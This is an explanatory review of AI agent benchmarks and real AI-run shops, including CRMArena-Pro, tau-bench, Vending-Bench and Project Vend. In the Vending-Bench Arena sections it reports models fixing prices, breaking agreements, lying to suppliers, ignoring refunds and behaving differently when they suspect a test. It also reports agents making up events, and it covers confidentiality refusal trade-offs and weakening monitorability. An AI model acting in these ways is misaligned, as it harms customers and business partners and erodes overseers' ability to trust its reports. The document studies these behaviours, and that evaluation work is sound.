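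Language models generated the records within Salesforce's real table structure. To relate the records to one another, the researchers used 21 latent variables, hidden settings that influence several things at once. In the lamp shop, for example, a setting for careless packing could increase both Adler's returns and complaints about its lamps. The researchers then removed duplicates, checked formats, and used rules and a language model to look for implausible content.

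They also hired experienced CRM professionals. Each expert received an introduction to one of the companies, carried out five of the benchmark's tasks and rated the realism of the system and its data. For the business-to-business company, 66.7% of the experts chose "realistic" or "highly realistic", compared with 62.3% for the consumer company. Salesforce gives a figure of 90% in an article about its simulation tools. That figure may come from a different survey, but the paper describes how the researchers obtained theirs.

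The ratings are better evidence that individual records look realistic than that the relationships between them are. An expert who completes five tasks can notice an odd job title or an email that no customer would write, but is unlikely to notice that returns are spread too evenly across tens of thousands of records.

The benchmark has 19 types of task, grouped into four skills. It contains 100 questions of each type for each company, plus 480 about confidential information, for a total of 4,280. In the single-turn version, the agent receives the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, a language model plays a user with a randomly chosen personality, who often leaves out necessary details until the agent asks for them.

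Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average success rate of the nine models in the single-turn version. The table gives its results in per cent, first for the business-to-business company and then for the consumer company.

| Skill | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a process according to set rules | 83.0 / 90.0 | 54.5 / 40.0 |
| Querying records and calculating | 57.6 / 64.9 | 38.3 / 35.9 |
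| Checking quotes and solutions against company policy | 41.0 / 42.0 | 27.0 / 25.8 |
| Finding answers in articles, emails and call transcripts | 34.7 / 36.2 | 20.7 / 19.8 |
| Average | 54.1 / 58.3 | 35.1 / 30.0 |

Huang and colleagues summarise the results as a fall from about 58% to 35%, but the first number comes from the consumer company and the second from the business-to-business one. Within each company, the fall was 28 points for the consumer company and 19 for the business-to-business one.

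The researchers examined 20 conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. In nine, the agent did not get all the information it needed. In one, the simulated user misunderstood the request and gave an irrelevant reply. They treat this as a 5% error rate for the simulated user, although with a sample of 20 the true rate could be as high as about 25%. Models that did better overall also tended to ask for clarification more often.

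These results date from May 2025, and the models tested include o1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current agent would do. The comparison between single-turn and multi-turn versions is more useful because it shows a difficulty that would not appear in a test with complete instructions.

### Keeping secrets

The confidentiality questions test whether the agent refuses to disclose other customers' personal details, internal performance figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. With the standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 2.9% of these questions in the business-to-business company.

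Huang and colleagues then added explicit instructions to decline requests for sensitive information. The table shows single-turn results before and after this change, along with completion of two types of customer-facing task.

| Model | Sensitive requests refused (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 → 62.9 | 8.5 → 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 → 37.5 | 18.1 → 17.7 |
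| GPT-4o | 0 → 34.2 | 12.2 → 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 → 24.2 | 38.8 → 33.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 → 1.7 | 20.6 → 22.5 |

The researchers describe a trade-off between confidentiality and getting work done. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that description, but three of the nine models completed at least as many ordinary tasks with the added instructions as without them. The instructions generally worked less well in conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused only 47.9% of sensitive requests and Gemini 2.0 Flash's completion of ordinary tasks fell from 26.1% to 15.1%.

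An agent that refused every request would get a perfect confidentiality score, so the refusal rate means little without the other column. The test also gives the agent access to everything and relies on its judgement. A company could instead restrict what the agent's account can read, which would protect many of these secrets even when the model failed to refuse a request.

### Simulated customers and real people

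In the multi-turn results, task difficulty depends on how the simulated user behaves. Two groups of researchers tested this in early 2026 by having people play the customer in *τ-bench*, the test of customer-service agents, where a language model normally plays that role. Each person received a task description, such as booking a particular flight or returning an order, and chatted with the agent.

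Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and a ninth had 22. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen the tasks by running each candidate five times with simulated customers and picking three at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs.

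The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with the Americans, about five points below its average with simulated customers, which was 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. For some groups of tasks, the differences were larger and went in opposite directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with them.

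To summarise these differences, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

For each difficulty level i, hᵢ is the success rate with people, sᵢ is the success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the level's share of the conversations with people. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so differences in opposite directions cannot cancel out. The result for the Americans was 15.1 points.

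Part of that error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. The hardest level therefore probably includes some tasks that the agent failed by chance, and more runs with simulated customers would have raised their success rate too. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%. The agent averaged about 68% with the same simulated customer over all 115 retail tasks, so a repeat would more likely have raised that level's rate than lowered it, although each level contained only three tasks.

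The model that played the customer also affected the score. Across all the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that compared two agents tested with different simulated customers could therefore easily choose the worse agent.

The simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions. Testing with them also did not reveal a difference between groups of real people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who said they spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black Americans who said they spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The difference between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education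 and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant.

The second, larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 people and covered 165 retail and airline tasks. Three separate groups each worked through the full set, so the researchers could measure how much people differed from one another before comparing them with 31 simulated customers.

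They combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour, and each uses counts of features such as polite phrases. If M is the simulated customers' value and H is the people's, the score is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

If 60% of simulated customers' messages contained a polite phrase and 20% of people's did, the score would be 50. The other two measures compare simulated customers with people on the agent's success rate and on their ratings of the agent. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulated customer with the highest index, and GPT-5.1.

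| Measure | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Index (average) | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

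The simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people were more likely to push back. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates. CRMArena-Pro avoids some of this by instructing simulated users to hold details back, but it does not compare those users with people.

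The gap is smaller than the index indicates if the only goal is to predict success rates. DeepSeek-V3.1's score of 88.1 corresponds to an average difference of about 12 points from people, compared with about 8 points between two groups of people. Most of its lower index comes from communication style and ratings. The index weights all six measures equally, so excessive politeness counts as much as a wrong success rate.

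The four models in the study that were trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general models. Several of the four were small, though, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

The participants in both studies were following instructions, not dealing with real problems, and most came from a website that pays people to take part in research. Someone who has really lost the money they paid for a flight might lie, lose their temper or hang up, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than these studies measured.

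### How graders go wrong

The success rates also depend on the grader, which in *τ-bench* mainly compares databases. In some tasks, the database should not change, such as when a passenger asks for a refund that the airline's policy forbids. An agent that does nothing then leaves the database in the same state as one that refuses and explains why. In a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent could pass some *τ-bench* tasks.

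Builders can detect this problem by running an idle agent and publishing its score, as CoffeeBench does with its idle firm. They can also require the agent to state its refusal. Zhou and colleagues knew that audits had found faults in the version of *τ-bench* they used. They used the same tasks for people and simulated customers, so comparing the two is still informative, but the success rates themselves are less reliable.

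A comparison of databases can also fail a good agent. If a customer would accept a refund as either cash or a gift card, but the correct database contains only the cash refund, an agent that issues a gift card fails. The search for required information can also pass a wrong answer, because it looks for matching text. An agent that should report 10 available items but reports 110 would pass, since "110" contains "10".

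CRMArena-Pro looks for an exact answer where there is one, such as the identification number of a record. For longer answers, it measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is "The warranty does not cover water damage". An agent that answers "The warranty does cover water damage" uses six of the seven words and adds none, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 6/7. The combined score, called F1, is

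2 × 1 × (6/7) / (1 + 6/7) ≈ 0.92

The answer "No" is correct and scores zero.

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so that no single wording is required. For a late parcel, it might award a point each for an apology, a new delivery date and an offer of a refund. An agent that never looked up the parcel could invent a date and still get all three points, because the rubric doesn't check whether the date is right. Comparing the date with the carrier's records would catch this, but the builder has to anticipate the mistake.

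A language model can judge answers that no rule or list covers, but it has biases. When Zhou and colleagues asked people and models to rate the same conversations, GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. Overrating every agent by the same amount would not change their ranking, but it would still mislead a company that planned to launch any agent rated above, for example, four out of five.

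CRMArena-Pro uses GPT-4o to judge whether agents refused requests for confidential information, and GPT-4o is also one of the models it tests. The risk of bias is probably smaller than it would be for judging overall quality, because refusals are easier to judge, but people could check for bias by grading a sample of the same answers.

Zhou and colleagues also found that *τ-bench*'s pass-or-fail score had little relation to how people rated the quality of the service. Both measures may still be right, because a customer may be delighted by a refund that breaks the airline's policy and annoyed by a correct refusal. A company needs to know both whether the agent followed the policy and whether the customer was satisfied.

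## Vending-Bench: a shop whose suppliers are language models

Vending-Bench is a simulated vending-machine business in which an agent negotiates with wholesalers over months of simulated time. Language models play the wholesalers, and their replies determine what the agent pays for stock. The language models that play customers in *τ-bench* and CRMArena-Pro take part in only one short conversation. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, released Vending-Bench in February 2025 and a second version that November. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines in the same place. Some of them have colluded to fix prices, broken agreements and lied to suppliers.

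### The first version

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives the agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots that costs $2 a day to run. The agent finds products and wholesalers through a real web search, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. For physical tasks, it instructs a second language model, which stands in for a worker, to load the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool call takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

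Each of these jobs is easy, but Backlund and Petersson wanted to know whether a model could keep doing them for months without losing track. They also wanted to measure how well models acquire money, because an AI system would need to do this in many of the scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

The products and wholesalers are real. When the agent emails a wholesaler's real address, the program looks the company up online and GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's reply. GPT-4o also makes up a reference price, a usual level of sales and a price elasticity for each product. The program adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety on offer, and adds random noise. As in the other simulated shops, whether a higher price increases profit depends on the elasticity. RetailBench's elasticities have their own problems, but they at least come from a store's sales.

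This design also makes the test hard to repeat exactly. The program stores GPT-4o's three numbers for each product, but the suppliers' replies are partly random and web search results change over time, so two agents that send the same email may get different prices. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of lucky negotiations, but it cannot correct for search results that changed between one model's test and the next. E-Commerce Bench avoids random variation in suppliers' prices by having a program set them.

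### Early breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The table shows some of their results.

| Operator | Average net worth ($) | Lowest net worth ($) | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,218 | 476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | 907 | 369 | 831 |
| One person | 844 | 844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | 335 | 266 | 258 |

Every model failed in some runs, usually after a mistake about a delivery. On the morning of the expected delivery date given in an email, the agent would assume the goods had already arrived, although they might come later that day. The worker would then report that there was nothing to load. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded by declaring the business closed. When its account was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls instead of making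 them.

These models are now very old, and their breakdowns matter mainly as history. Backlund and Petersson found evidence that the models didn't fail because their memory filled up. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across nine models, the day memory filled had little correlation with the day sales stopped (0.167).

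The scoring made some runs look more successful than they were. Net worth included unsold stock at its wholesale price, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run kept ordering new goods while it had plenty in storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more in the bank than the $500 it started with. A model that gave up early also lost little money, because the clock stopped when it stopped using its tools, and so did the daily fees. Sonnet's worst score, $476, is the starting cash minus twelve days' fees, yet it is higher than the average for GPT-4o, which sold 258 units.

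### Vending-Bench 2

The second version runs for a full simulated year and counts only the money in the bank at the end, which removes both of these problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, the other main changes are suppliers that try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

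The table combines the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with the results the company published on 24 September 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

| Model | Where published | Average final balance ($) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Leaderboard | 15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September post | 14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Leaderboard | 11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Leaderboard | 10,937 |
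| Grok 4.7 | September post | 10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Leaderboard | 9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September post | 9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | Leaderboard | 9,047 |

The leaderboard describes its scores as averages of five runs, while the September post gives six runs per model. With either number, some rankings are uncertain. For example, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by $245, but the published margins on their scores are $2,094 and $1,181, respectively.

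Newer models have not always done better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also often left its vending machine mostly empty. It did better with less reasoning. At the "Max" setting it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at "High", so the harness had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost more information as a result.

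Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. A gap that wide can outweigh almost any other decision a shopkeeper makes, so much of the score seems to depend on how well one language model persuades another. Bargaining is a real business skill, but a wholesaler with costs to cover would eventually stop conceding, whereas a language model may not. The final balance does not separate bargaining from stocking or pricing. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending simulation, criticizes final-outcome measures in general for the same reason and measures performance at individual sites.

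### One person and an estimate of $63,000

Andon Labs set the human baseline for the first version by having one person play for five hours through a chat interface. The player had no prior knowledge of the task and worked from the same instructions as the models. The player completed 67 simulated days and finished with $844.

The human player ranks below o3-mini but played for fewer days. The player gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5.13 a day. On average, o3-mini gained $407 and was still making sales on day 86, so it gained at most $4.73 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly ahead of the player in both total and daily gains. Every model went bankrupt at least once. The player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, but a single run cannot show how consistent people are.

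For the second version, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, or about $173 a day from one vending machine. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that, and Epoch AI concludes that even the top models reach "only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". But the $63,000 is a calculation of what a good strategy might earn, not the result of a skilled person playing the simulated year. It depends on how far suppliers will lower their prices and how much the simulated customers will buy. Andon Labs built the simulator, so it may know things about both that a player would have to discover. A hand-written strategy like those in Business Arena, using only the agents' tools, would be better evidence of how much a player could make.

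### The July competition

In the Arena, agents can email each other, trade and send money. They know that their rivals are AI models but see only human pseudonyms. They can also write to the management, but it never intervened. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every message received the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

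In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch story quoted by Reece (2026). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to a Ukrainian version of the story (Sizov, 2026). Opus accused Sol of manipulation and matched its price, and Sol then asked the management to punish Opus.

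One cent mattered so much because Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option. Suppose they want 30 bottles a day. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells ten and makes a profit of $6.50. If one agent charges $2.14 while the others keep their promise, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20. Once the others match its price, each makes $6.40. Few real customers would walk past the nearest machine to save a cent, so a real shopkeeper would gain much less by breaking such a promise.

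Opus 5 went on to break more agreements than its rivals. Andon Labs counted 11 broken truces for Opus across all runs, two for Sol and one for Kimi. These are totals, and without knowing how many truces each model made, nobody can say which was least likely to keep its word. TechFeed describes some of what Opus did:

- It offered to stop undercutting its rivals while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep doing so on the most profitable products.
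- It abandoned an agreement with Kimi and said nothing for a week.
- It set itself up as a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices.
- It told suppliers about better offers from competitors that did not exist.

Opus also rejected one price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. But it proposed that each operator sell different products, a way of dividing the market that the same law can prohibit. Over six runs, Opus paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty.

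In this competition, TechFeed reports, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi third with about $3,200. Opus broke the most agreements, and Sol paid far more than Opus in refunds. Several news reports gave Opus's result in the competition as $11,182, which is actually its average final balance when it ran a machine alone. That balance includes the opening $500, so the profit was about $10,682. TechRepublic called the $11,182 a record for "competitive vending machine operation", and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) put Opus first based on it.

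### A disposition to cheat for profit

Andon Labs has reported similar conduct since early 2026. Futurism describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

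These models lied without being told to. They had a profit target, rivals or suppliers to deal with, and little supervision, and many companies will deploy agents under similar conditions. Some also recognised that what they were doing was wrong. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

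Different models also behave differently in the same simulation, which is hard to explain if the rules alone determine their conduct. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude and said that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which could explain part of the gap, although Andon Labs found that the share about coordinating prices was also more than twice as high.

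Conduct that does not help an agent win is also evidence of its disposition. Fable 5 finished last in the Arena despite its cartels, so an agent that was simply playing the simulation well might not have colluded. Fable 5 may still have expected collusion to help.

### Or a game played to win

The other explanation is that the models treat the task as a game. In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, players routinely promise support and then attack, which isn't usually taken as a sign that they would cheat a business partner. Vending-Bench has several features of such a game. The agent is scored only on its final balance, so it has to make as much money as possible, and in the Arena more than its rivals. The management does nothing, and an unpaid refund appears to carry no clear penalty.

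The suppliers also give the agent an incentive to lie, because they are language models that may lower their prices in response to an invented rival quote. The same lie would gain nothing in E-Commerce Bench, where the program ignores everything in a message except the offer. How often an agent lies in Vending-Bench therefore reflects how well lying works there, as well as the agent's own tendencies.

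Some of the models' reasoning directly supports this explanation. Before agreeing to raise drink prices by about a third, Opus 4.8 wrote, "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim." Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But suspicion of a simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that the model usually avoided misconduct out of fear of the consequences rather than on principle. Good and bad behavior by such a model are therefore both weak evidence of how honest it is.

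These clues come from reasoning that the models wrote down, and such evidence may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, describes how one AI model can monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model believes the shop is real just because it never mentions a simulation.

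Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, does not find the game explanation reassuring. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. An agent running a real shop would see the same kinds of emails, balances and tool results. An agent that cheats only in simulations would still cheat a real supplier if it mistook the real shop for a simulation.

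This reply seems right about the risk but does not show how large it is. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models. TechFeed points out that Anthropic's standard audits and the Arena test different conditions, so both findings could be true. The Arena results are good evidence that some models will deceive a counterparty when profit is the only goal and nobody enforces the rules. They don't measure how often the same models would do so in a company that prohibited it.

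Changing the conditions one at a time would help distinguish between the two explanations. In CoffeeBench, adding one sentence about an audit or fraud stopped the inflated trades. In the Arena, Andon Labs could have the management fine agents for broken promises in some runs, and instruct agents not to mislead anyone in others. An agent that changed its behaviour only when there were fines would be responding to enforcement, while one that also followed the instruction without fines might have assumed that bluffing was part of the task. Telling the agent that the shop is real would be less informative, because a model that already suspects a test may not believe it. Andon Labs also runs real shops, where the customers are people even if the model thinks it is being tested.

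## Project Vend: the same kind of shop with real customers

Project Vend put an AI agent in charge of a real office shop much like the simulated one in Vending-Bench. It began in early 2025 in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs supplied the equipment and physical labour. In 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Some of the problems that followed had already appeared in the simulation, but others appeared only with real people.

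### Phase one: Claude Sonnet 3.7

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It also had an email tool for ordering goods and for asking Andon Labs to restock the shop for an hourly fee.

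The email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesalers without making this clear to the agent, so phase one tested Claudius with real customers but not real suppliers.

The shop lost money, but Anthropic shows the loss only in a chart, without giving a total. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought many metal cubes, which it then offered for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

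Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

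It also made things up. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March, it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named "Sarah" and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning, it said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

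Other models had similar problems in other offices. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven vending machines, six models and over 500 users. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by Andon Labs' staff.

In the worst example, Claude Sonnet 4 ran a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By its own estimate, it had accepted orders that would cost $493,345 to fill and bring in $40. It cancelled the orders after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable.

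### Phase two: new models, tools and colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports much better results. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. By December 2025 the business had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Loss-making weeks were "largely eliminated". Anthropic again gives no total in its text, but it includes an internal message that lists revenue of $2,649.20 so far in the third quarter, against a target of $15,000.

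Claudius now had customer-management software, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering, but a person still had to approve and make its purchases.

Claudius also gained two AI colleagues. "Clothius" designed and ordered custom merchandise, and "Seymour Cash" acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on financial decisions. Cash and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence".

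The agents still missed some obvious problems. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

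Claudius was also easy to deceive. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed that everyone in one part of the company supported "Big Dawg", which a colleague, Mihir, had suggested. Claudius accepted this claim without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive, and the project's staff had to step in.

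Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### What caused the improvement

Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and number of agents, and kept adjusting them throughout phase two. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell engraved tungsten cubes at a profit. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much each one helped.

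Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. This probably helped, since it addressed the mistake that had caused the steepest loss. But the procedure depended on the new research tools, and a newer model may have followed it more reliably than Sonnet 3.7 would have.

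Cash, the chief executive, was less clearly helpful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash.

Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which could have reduced discounts even if the agent was no better at refusing. For example, if requests fell from 100 a month to 20 and Claudius still granted half of them, discounts would fall from 50 to 10. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to compare the share of requests that Claudius granted before and after the changes.

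Separating the effects of the model and the tools would take at least four shops running at the same time: the old model with the old tools, the old model with the new tools, and the new model with each. More shops could test the effect of the chief executive. The newsroom trial of both set-ups came closer to this comparison, but it was meant to find weaknesses, so it could not show how either would do with ordinary customers.

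### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened Andon Market in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and interviewed staff by phone. The shop sells books, candles, games and branded merchandise.

Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right; in August, The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reported that the shop had made sales but no profit. By September, the balance had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted by Slashdot. The balance had fallen by about $8,000 a month,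 though some of that money probably went on opening the shop.

Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty wasn't authorized to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

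People do more than the physical work. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", while the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back to avoid leaving customers unattended.

In August, Luna became known for firing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Andon Labs acknowledged that it had needed to intervene and called the dismissal "a single event", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

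### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café also opened in April 2026, with human baristas and an AI manager called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. The Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink. The café had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, but most of the spending had gone on one-off set-up costs, so it was too early to judge the business.

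Later figures are more discouraging. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. The café had taken roughly $220 a day in its first few weeks, which ten sales would match only if they averaged $22.

Mona did well at getting the café started. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and sometimes ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

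*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, which adds that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

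Andon Labs formally employs the staff of both businesses, so their jobs do not depend on an agent's judgement alone.

### Simulation and reality compared

The first Vending-Bench came out before Project Vend, so its results can serve as a rough prediction of what would go wrong in the real shop. The second version of the benchmark came out after months of experience with real vending machines.

| | First Vending-Bench | Real businesses | Did the simulation reveal the problem? |
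|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula decides what they buy | They haggle, joke and ask for unusual goods | No. The second version added demands for refunds |
| Suppliers | A language model answers emails | Some stop replying | No. The second version added hard bargaining and failed deliveries |
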